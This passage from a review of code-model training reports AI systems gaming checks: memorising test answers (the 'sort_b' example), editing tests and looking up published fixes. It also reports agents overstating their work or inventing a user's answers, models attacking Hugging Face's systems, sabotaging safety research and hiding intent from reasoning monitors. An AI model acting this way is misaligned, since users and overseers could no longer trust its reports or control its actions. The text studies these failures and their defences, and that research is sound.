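Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because a model that tries many answers will find the empty one if it earns a high reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, which is designed to avoid this. Its detector is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on collections of known vulnerable code. The detector checks each program the code model writes for one named weakness, such as SQL injection. The other parts of the reward compare the program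 with what the same model wrote for the same request before this training.

| Part of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Format (F) | 1 if the code is in a properly marked block, otherwise 0 |
| Security (V) | 2 if the detector finds no such weakness, otherwise 0 |
| Length (L) | 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original; −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter; −2 otherwise |
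| Structure (A) | 0 to 1, for similarity to the original's syntax |

The total is F + V + L + V × L × (1 + A).

Suppose the original program built its query by joining strings. A version that uses separate parameters, with about the same length and a structural similarity of 0.9, scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.9 = 7.8. Leaving the flaw in place scores 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. An empty block gets the security points but loses on length, so it scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. With only the format and security parts, the empty block and the real fix would each have scored 3.

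This reward is calculated without running the program. It uses length and structure as proxies for whether the code works, because writing tests for 24,000 training requests would have cost too much. A fix with a typo that breaks the query could still earn nearly full marks. The reward also favours small repairs, which suits the database query but not the password-reset link, where the secure version needs a new database column and a different design.

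The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, averaged over two benchmarks. In the last column, each secure program receives credit in proportion to how well it works.

| Training | Secure | Function score | Secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX avoided the large loss of functionality seen with the other two methods. On ordinary exercises, the model's score rose from 80% to 83% with SecCoderX but fell to 62% with SafeCoder. These results come from one team's tests of its competitors, but the large loss fits what *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* found for SafeCoder.

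The gain in secure, working code is modest, between 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points for the three models Wu and colleagues trained. Their figure of about 10% is relative to the starting rate. In one of the benchmarks, a language model estimated whether the code worked by reading it. On CWEval, which runs the code, the three models changed by −0.9, +3.9 and +1.4 points. CWEval has 119 tasks, so one point is just over one task. SecCoderX's main achievement so far is making code somewhat more secure without breaking it.

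The requests used in training also have to give the model an opportunity to write something insecure. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a small model on programming-contest puzzles, with a reward based 60% on function and 40% on security as judged by Bandit. In their pilot test of four versions of the model on 20 puzzles each, every program passed Bandit. If the programs written during training were as clean, the security term added the same 0.4 to every program's reward, so the model could learn nothing from it.

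A program that solves a contest puzzle reads some numbers and prints an answer, with no database to inject into or password to leak. Some programs also passed Bandit because they were broken, since only 15% to 60% of all programs, depending on the version, were valid Python. The average total reward was 0.40 or 0.41, about what a program would earn for passing Bandit alone. Sijwali and Saha present the work as a test of their software and list a broader security check among the next steps. SecCoderX avoided tasks with so little to secure by generating its requests from known vulnerable code, so that each one gives the model an opportunity to introduce a particular flaw.

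### What detectors miss

A model trained against a vulnerability detector also learns the detector's errors. On four collections of labelled code, SecCoderX's detector caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, and 59% of its warnings were correct. Training with this detector will therefore reward some vulnerable programs and fail to reward many secure ones. Static analysers can miss far more. de Moura and colleagues cite a test on code from an early version of GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of programs, while manual review found it in 74%.

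Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested whether satisfying a checker makes code safer. They had GPT-5.4 mini write programs for CWEval and revise them over five rounds, with feedback from one of four checkers. Hidden tests then measured how many programs worked and were secure.

| Source of feedback | Rise in programs the checker called secure | Rise in programs passing the hidden tests |
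|---|---|---|
| A model reads the code | 16.0 points | none |
| A model writes attacks and predicts the correct results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model writes attacks, and a judge examines what happened | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |

The last row is the researchers' own system, FALCON. For the customer lookup, it might submit the peculiar name, record that the function returned the whole table, and then check whether that record shows a violation. This is easier than determining whether any input could make the code misbehave. GPT-5.2 was correct 88% of the time when it judged records of this kind and 61% when it judged source code.

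Le and colleagues then trained two small models with several checkers as rewards. All the resulting models learned to score well on their own reward, but those trained on FALCON's attacks did better on the hidden tests than those trained on a static analyser or a learned scorer. Combining FALCON with either of the others worked better still. So SecCoderX may well have been limited more by its detector, which reads code, than by reinforcement learning itself.

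*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to whole projects. It generated security tests that check the effect of an attack, such as whether a planted script runs, and accept any fix that prevents it. Human-written tests sometimes reject a good fix because it differs from the one the original programmer chose. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on the new tests raised its rate of working solutions by 19.7 points and its security rate by 6.2, compared with 14.9 and 4.4 for human-written tests. With the new tests, the rate of working solutions still rose about three times as much as the security rate, so the gap between them grew.

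### Train more, or check afterwards?

Coding agents can often identify the flaws in code they write. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked five agents, including one running GPT-6 Astra, to fill gaps in real C and C++ projects. Each project had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure or insecure. The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average in the insecure versions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. Yet when asked to review their vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time.

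Training on isolated pairs may not be enough, because a model that has learned to prefer separate parameters may still join strings in a project where every other file does so. Maintainers reject code that ignores a project's conventions, so developers usually want agents to copy the surrounding style, but here that preference conflicts with the norm of writing secure code. In most cases, agents copied flaws more often when told to follow the existing style. Warning them about bugs in existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

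A separate review seems like an easy improvement because it uses knowledge the agent already has. However, it adds time to every task, whereas training is done once, and a reviewer that also raises false alarms will soon irritate people. Review also gets harder as projects grow. FALCON's repair loop added about 25 points on CWEval's short functions, but only 3 to 5 points when Le and colleagues put it inside agents working on full projects. GPT-5.4, for instance, went from passing the security criterion on 20% of tasks to 25%.

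Another option is to have the model write several programs and keep the best. Kadam compared 66 published techniques with this simple method, using an analyser to help rank the programs. Only one technique beat it on its main goal by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce. *SecCodePRM* (2026) reports that choosing programs with a learned scorer raised the share of working, secure code on CWEval by about 13 points, and the share of working code by 11. That is considerably more than SecCoderX gained by training, though the models and baselines differ. Anyone proposing a new training method should have to show that it works better than using the same computing power to generate more programs.

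Using different models may also help. For 44% of the tasks in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, at least one of the six agents produced a secure solution, compared with 25% for the best agent alone. Choosing among the agents' answers would reach 44% only if the selection method always recognised the secure one.

It still makes sense to train models to avoid flaws like the joined query, which are common, easy to label and visible in a few tokens. If a model avoids them by default, developers have fewer warnings to deal with. The training should preferably use rewards from real attacks, and it makes sense to scan the code afterwards for remaining flaws. For flaws that are less familiar or depend on the rest of the project, current training results are too weak to justify skipping the review.

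Sometimes the best fix is outside the model. de Moura and colleagues studied model-written programs that verify digital signatures, which are unsafe if they let the sender choose the verification method. Among working programs, 73% in Go and 71% in C had this flaw, but only 4% in Python. The Python library will not run unless the programmer names a method, so the models name one. A project could similarly give its agents a database function that accepts only fixed queries with separate parameters.

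Using a library doesn't determine who should be allowed to see what, and a general reminder doesn't seem to solve the problem either. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder, agents remained almost as bad at withholding information. More specific instructions may work better, as they did in a small test by Singh and colleagues.

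## Why do code models cheat on tests and overstate their work?

Code models cheat on tests because training rewards them for passing, and solving the problem is usually not the only way to pass. They overstate their work partly because a test suite scores the code but not the message that comes with it. These two failures of honesty often occur together, but either can occur alone. An agent may write a program that only handles the test cases and say so openly, or write a sound program and falsely claim to have tested it.

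### How memorised answers earn full marks

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. Three tests check that `[3, 1, 2]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`, that `[5, 4]` becomes `[4, 5]`, and that `[7]` stays as it is. Here are two attempts:

```python
def sort_a(numbers):
    result = []
    for n in numbers:
        place = 0
        while place < len(result) and result[place] < n:
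            place += 1
        result.insert(place, n)
    return result

def sort_b(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if numbers == [5, 4]:
        return [4, 5]
    return numbers
```

`sort_a` inserts each number in its proper place, so it works on any list. `sort_b` returns stored answers for two of the tests and returns every other list unchanged. Both pass all three tests, so a reward based on the share of tests passed is the same for both. `sort_b` is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

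On an easy task this does little harm, because a model nearly always writes something like `sort_a`. On a hard task, most honest attempts fail. If honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.2 and stored answers always earn 1, training makes stored answers more common, as long as the model sometimes tries them.

The reward also doesn't depend on how the model describes its work. For `sort_b`, the model gets the same reward whether it says "I wrote a general sorting function" or "I stored the answers to your tests". Adding a judge who reads the message won't help much unless the judge checks it against the code, since the false message sounds better.

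### Three ways to measure cheating

The obvious check is to run tests that the model hasn't seen. If ten hidden tests include two lists that are already in order, `sort_b` passes only those two. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure reward hacking by the difference:

gap = score on visible tests − score on hidden tests

For `sort_b` the gap is 100 − 20 = 80 percentage points.

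SpecBench's 30 tasks are much larger, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests check them in combination, without adding requirements beyond those in the instructions.

In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. It wrote a real but incomplete compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it stored the expected results for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software directing the search kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

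That agent plainly cheated, but a large gap can also have an innocent cause. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each kind of query, and the pieces didn't work together. One such program scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. An honest programmer who made the same design mistake would have the same 65-point gap, though Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as evidence of gaming. They found that deliberate exploits were rare. The gap is best read as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate the code's quality. It tends to be larger in large projects, with the 90th-percentile gap rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size only weakly predicted the gap in any single run.

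In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect cheating: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that reads the problem and the finished program. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and change most of the tests. People then reviewed the programs that at least one method had flagged.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, blatant cheating was rare. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, stored answers three times, and Codex, running GPT-5, did so once. Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, altered the tests once. Claude Code also wrote 30 programs that relied on a rule of thumb, for example by solving small cases properly and printing 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these separately because such a program may be an agent's best effort.

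Six of Claude Code's programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Of these, one had stored answers, three used a rule of thumb, and two were honest attempts. Three more programs that used a rule of thumb passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. The check for edited files misses any cheating inside the program. It also flagged Gemini CLI for deleting the tests after passing them, which was probably tidying up. The model judge worked best, and adding hidden tests to it helped very little.

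The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as tests that accept only one answer when the problem allows many. On these nine, Codex stored answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the contrast with the other 145 is large.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) make the tests faulty on purpose in *ImpossibleBench*. In the sorting example, they might change a test to require that `[5, 4]` become `[4, 6]`. They tell the model to follow the written instructions, and to stop and explain if a test contradicts them. A program can pass only by breaking the instructions, so the researchers don't mistake incompetence for cheating.

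On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve several files of a real project, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two checks contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, although the prompt forbade it, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

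Later models cheat less often, but they still cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when the prompt told it not to. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. Because these problems can't be solved honestly, the rates are weak evidence of how often the same models cheat on ordinary tasks.

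### Looking up the answer

Many benchmarks use bugs that somebody has already fixed in public, so an agent can search for the fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit that Cursor published in June 2026. The audit used a model to review the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, without showing it which attempts had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history.

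Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 14 points. Retrieved fixes had accounted for 63% of its original score, or about 55 points, so the model could apparently solve roughly three quarters of the tasks where it had looked up the fix.

Cursor also compared several models on a benchmark covering other programming languages. The models ran at their highest listed settings.

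| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Restricting internet access reduces Opus 4.8's apparent lead over Opus 4.6 from 15 points to 6. Some of each model's drop in score may also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

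Whether a lookup is cheating depends on the purpose of the task. A developer with a broken program would often be glad if an agent found an existing fix, and Jain accepts that some benchmarks should allow lookups. Lookups make the benchmark score misleading because people read it as a measure of how well the model solves bugs.

The person giving instructions can make shortcuts more likely. Jain notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when prompted to keep working without stopping. In *Chasing the Public Score*, researchers had a user repeatedly press an agent to raise its score on a file that contained the correct answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited those answers within ten rounds.

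### False reports in real work

Benchmarks for cheating mostly don't measure what the agent tells its user. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study of false reports in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce published the study in August 2026. It covered 8,600 coding sessions from Transluce's own work and from the public collection that Baumann and colleagues built. A model compared each agent's statements with the commands the agent had run and the results it had received. The model flagged overselling if a reasonable user would have concluded from those statements that the work was more complete, or better tested, than the record supported.

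About 1.8% of the public sessions contained a severe case, meaning one that was blatant or had serious consequences. In one, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved them all as the user's decisions, and the user later asked where the answers had come from.

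If that rate held everywhere, a developer who ran ten sessions a day would have a severe case about every six days. The estimate is fairly cautious, because a second model argued against each severe finding and could overturn it. Unlike the complaints Tang and colleagues collected, the estimate includes false reports that the developer never noticed. But the judge had trouble spotting misleading omissions, and the sessions came from self-selected developers and different mixes of tasks, so the results can't be used to rank models.

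Overselling is probably more common when the work is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports frequent overselling by Anthropic's models and less by Codex, but these observations come mostly from giving agents long, difficult jobs without supervision.

AI companies' own tests suggest that newer models report more honestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that they make fewer false claims of having completed tasks than previous models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of an earlier card, reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate as high as 65% presumably comes from a test designed to provoke dishonesty, so neither figure is comparable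 with Transluce's.

The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of honesty. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its recent models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero calls the evidence mixed, and the main studies do point in different directions:

| Source | Do more capable models cheat more? |
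|---|---|
| Jain | Yes for newer Claude models; no clear rise for GPT models |
| Zhong and colleagues | Generally yes, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | No; stronger models had smaller gaps |
| Gabor and colleagues | No clear trend over time; a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models |

METR, which ran the study of maintainers described earlier, also recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same software.

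Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Suppose an agent cheats only when it is stuck. Then

rate of successful cheating = chance of being stuck × chance of trying to cheat when stuck × chance that the cheat works

A more capable model gets stuck less often but is better at making a cheat work. As an invented example, suppose a weak model gets stuck on 60% of tasks, tries to cheat on 20% of those, and succeeds in 50% of its attempts. It then cheats successfully on 6% of all tasks. A strong model with rates of 10%, 50% and 90% does so on 4.5%. On harder tasks, where the strong model also gets stuck 60% of the time, its rate rises to 27%. One model could therefore look more honest than another on an easy benchmark and less honest on a hard one.

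No task in ImpossibleBench can be passed honestly, so it measures only whether models are willing and able to cheat. SpecBench also counts ordinary design failures, which strong models make less often. Gabor and colleagues warn that a falling cheating rate on a fixed set of problems may only mean that models now cheat on harder problems instead. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

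The formula leaves out shortcuts that models take for convenience rather than as a last resort. For example, Opus 4.8 looked up many fixes that it could probably have written itself.

There is stronger evidence that methods of cheating have become more elaborate. In the most serious case Rogero describes, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, in July 2026. They were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been given.

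### The user or the grader?

A model that stores answers may have learned only a narrow trick or, more worryingly, it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and provide that, whatever the user asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that serves the user as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

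The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The choice doesn't affect how a Python program runs. If each copy adopts the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader over the user.

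The method was first tried on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, the developer or users. It worked well for the first two. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and the law. Its choices among those three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others.

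Another experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards finishing | Believed that the grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
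| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late snapshot kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that honesty earned the reward. A developer who tested honesty only in that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

OpenAI never released these snapshots, and they come from a single training run, so the percentages don't describe a product. Still, the result supports the idea that training against a grader can teach more than a set of tricks. Models trained to cheat also became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. The average shift in style rose from 33 to 86 points for one open model, gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for another, Kimi K2.5. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* likewise found that a tendency to cheat spread from one coding problem to others much more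 readily in the GPT-OSS family than in Qwen 3 models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now tracks how often the model mentions, in its written reasoning, how it will be graded. The card cautions that not observing failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings.

### Better tests and hidden tests

Faulty tests encourage cheating, so trainers can try to remove them. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent checks whether each training task has clear instructions and tests that match them. Some tests it rejected had nothing to do with the stated task, and others passed only if the output reproduced a programmer's typo. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

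Adding more tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent couldn't satisfy so many demands at once. More tests give a capable agent a reason to do the work, but they don't make an agent more capable.

Hiding the tests works better against deliberate cheating. In ImpossibleBench, it cut the success rate of cheating to almost zero, but agents solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored ordinary performance and prevented edits, but an agent could still write a program like `sort_b`.

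Some newer benchmarks combine these defences. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) keeps expected results where the agent's program can't read them and gives no credit if the program prevents tests from running. Where the official tests are public, it adds altered versions with new answers, so memorised outputs fail.

A proof can cover every input, which no set of tests can. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) rewards a model for each part of a mathematical proof that its program meets a formal specification. When agents also had to fix issues in real projects, the share they resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, as measured by tests hidden from them. The researchers still had to reject programs that altered the specification or assumed what they were meant to prove. A proof shows only that the program meets the specification, which may leave out something the developer wanted.

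Tests can't measure how good a web page looks, so trainers often have a model judge the page from its code and screenshots. The Qwen Team found that models in training learned to raise this judge's scores by writing ever longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser gave better results, and the code stopped getting longer.

### Penalties, and credit for admitting failure

A trainer can also penalise an agent for how it reached its answer. The Qwen Team built a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt and lowers the reward for suspicious steps, such as looking for the published fix. After each stage of training, a second agent looked for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table compares training with and without the monitor. A clean pass is a pass with no shortcut detected by the monitor, and the figures for all passes are the sum of the published figures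 for clean passes and passes with a detected shortcut.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

On average, passes that used a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary test score fell on all three benchmarks, so a company that looked only at that score would have released the model that cheated more often.

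The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the same monitor guided the training and measured the result. Any shortcut the monitor missed would count as a legitimate pass. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so it keeps updating the list.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning carries a different risk. Rogero notes that when trainers penalise bad intentions in the reasoning, a model can learn to hide them and go on cheating. (Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat during training, is meant to limit the wider damage and comes up in the next section.)

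Asking a model not to cheat has unpredictable effects. A strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on ImpossibleBench's short problems, but stricter wording reduced it only from 66% to 54% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer intended.

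Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let agents end a task by flagging it for a person to examine. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Training could reward the same behaviour. Suppose a model earns 1 for passing, −1 if a monitor catches it cheating, and a smaller amount a for admitting that it couldn't do the task. If the monitor catches a fraction d of cheats, cheating earns on average

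(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d

Admitting failure is the better choice for the model whenever its reward, a, is larger than the expected reward for cheating. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems. At those rates, cheating would earn about −0.75, so even a tiny reward for admitting failure would be enough. On SWE-bench tasks, the monitors caught only 42% to 65%. At 42%, cheating would earn 0.16, so a would have to be larger than that.

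Trainers can't freely raise a, the reward for admitting failure, to make up for a poor monitor. As a rises, the model gains less by solving the task instead of admitting failure, and it may give up early, much as Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions when an edit might lower its reward. In Højmark's results, the late o3 snapshot was honest when it believed that honesty would be graded. A model trained this way might therefore admit failure reliably in tests but still overstate its work to a user it doesn't expect to check.

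## Does learning bad coding habits affect a model's other behaviour?

It can. Fine-tuning on insecure code has made models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on tests has had similar effects. The size of the effect varies greatly between models, and researchers disagree about its cause.

### Insecure code, given without warning

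In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Nothing in the data identified the code as insecure. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also sometimes expressed hostility to humans or gave dangerous advice when asked everyday questions. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

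Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on a selected set of eight questions, and 5.9% on a larger set of 48. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. The 5.9% figure is probably the better guide to the fine-tuned model's general behaviour, because the team had fixed those 48 questions in advance.

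Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explained in a talk that the model still refused most harmful requests after the training but gave bad answers to harmless questions. The training therefore hadn't simply removed the model's safeguards.

The team also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user now asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reports basically no misalignment from either dataset.

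The class dataset's answers contain the same flawed code, yet training on it did not damage the model. Practice at writing vulnerabilities is therefore not enough to cause damage. The difference lies in what the answer implies about whoever gives it. Giving a beginner a flawed function without a warning is deceptive, while giving it to a teacher who requested it is helpful.

Later tests have made this comparison less clear. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the class dataset and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they worded the questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o barely showed this effect. In Nadaf's experiments on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, 4.5% to 8.0% of answers were misaligned after training on the class dataset, against 1.8% to 5.2% after training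 on the original dataset of unrequested insecure code. An innocent reason for the request seems to limit the spread in some models, but it isn't a dependable safeguard.

### When the bad habit is cheating

Few companies would deliberately train a model on 6,000 vulnerable programs, but many reward their models for passing tests that can also be passed by cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in November 2025, using coding environments from the company's own training. They gave the model information about possible cheats, then rewarded it for using them during reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the resulting models also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

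MacDiarmid's team tried to remove the misalignment with further training on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that this eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. Testing the model only in chat would have missed this remaining misalignment.

Other teams have reproduced the cheating more easily than the wider misbehaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes similar training at the UK AI Security Institute on open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. In a scenario where framing an innocent colleague would expand the model's own role, one of the most misaligned models did so in 65% of trials. On three other tests, its misalignment rate was between 2.5% and 5.5%.

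Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found a narrower effect in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The model gave no misaligned answers to the paper's standard questions, but it deceived people and undermined oversight more often.

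These results suggest that learning to cheat leads more readily to related faults, such as deception and interference with monitoring, than to open hostility. This is still serious for developers, who rely on an agent's account of its own work.

A small amount of bad data may be enough to start a bad habit. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that models learned to cheat from fine-tuning data in which only 1% of the examples contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning amplified the habit and spread it to other kinds of tasks.

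### Giving the model permission

Inoculation prompting tries to stop the spread by changing what the model is told during training. Take the earlier sorting task, where a program that stores the expected answers passes every test. The method works like this:

1. The trainer adds a line to each training prompt saying that only the tests matter here and that shortcuts are acceptable.
2. Reinforcement learning runs as usual, so attempts that store the answers still earn full marks and become more likely.
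3. The trainer removes the line before anyone uses the model.

Without the added line, step 2 rewards the model for doing something its user clearly wouldn't want, which may strengthen a general tendency to disregard users. With the line, a program that takes the same shortcut is following instructions, so the model has less bad behaviour to generalise from.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers a more mechanical explanation, which is that the added line makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The paper demonstrates this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, GPT-4.1 later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals.

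For insecure code, the researchers used a blunter line telling the model it was a malicious assistant. This almost eliminated emergent misalignment. A similar-looking line that mentioned writing code but no flaws had no such effect, so the line has to describe the behaviour to work.

In MacDiarmid's experiments, inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models that had learned to cheat scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they tested six prompts on a small Olmo model. Inoculated versions had the highest rates on two of the misalignment tests, though the researchers trained only one model per prompt.

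Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But its stated opinion poorly predicted how later training would affect it, since once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that weren't trained on the documents.

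Even when inoculation works, it leaves the original habit in place. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still cheated, and Tan's still wrote insecure code after the inoculating line was removed. A developer who asks for a sorting function could still get a table of stored answers, so the method can't replace sound tests or the security training described earlier. Choosing a good line in advance is also hard. Anthropic reports that prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate against it better, but not reliably. It also reports that longer training sometimes weakens the protection.

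### Good behaviour that depends on the question

A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They found it after three common remedies: mixing ordinary data into the bad data, training on ordinary data afterwards, and inoculation.

For the first two, they asked the standard questions both plainly and with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The second version resembles the insecure-code data but contains no request for anything bad.

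| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
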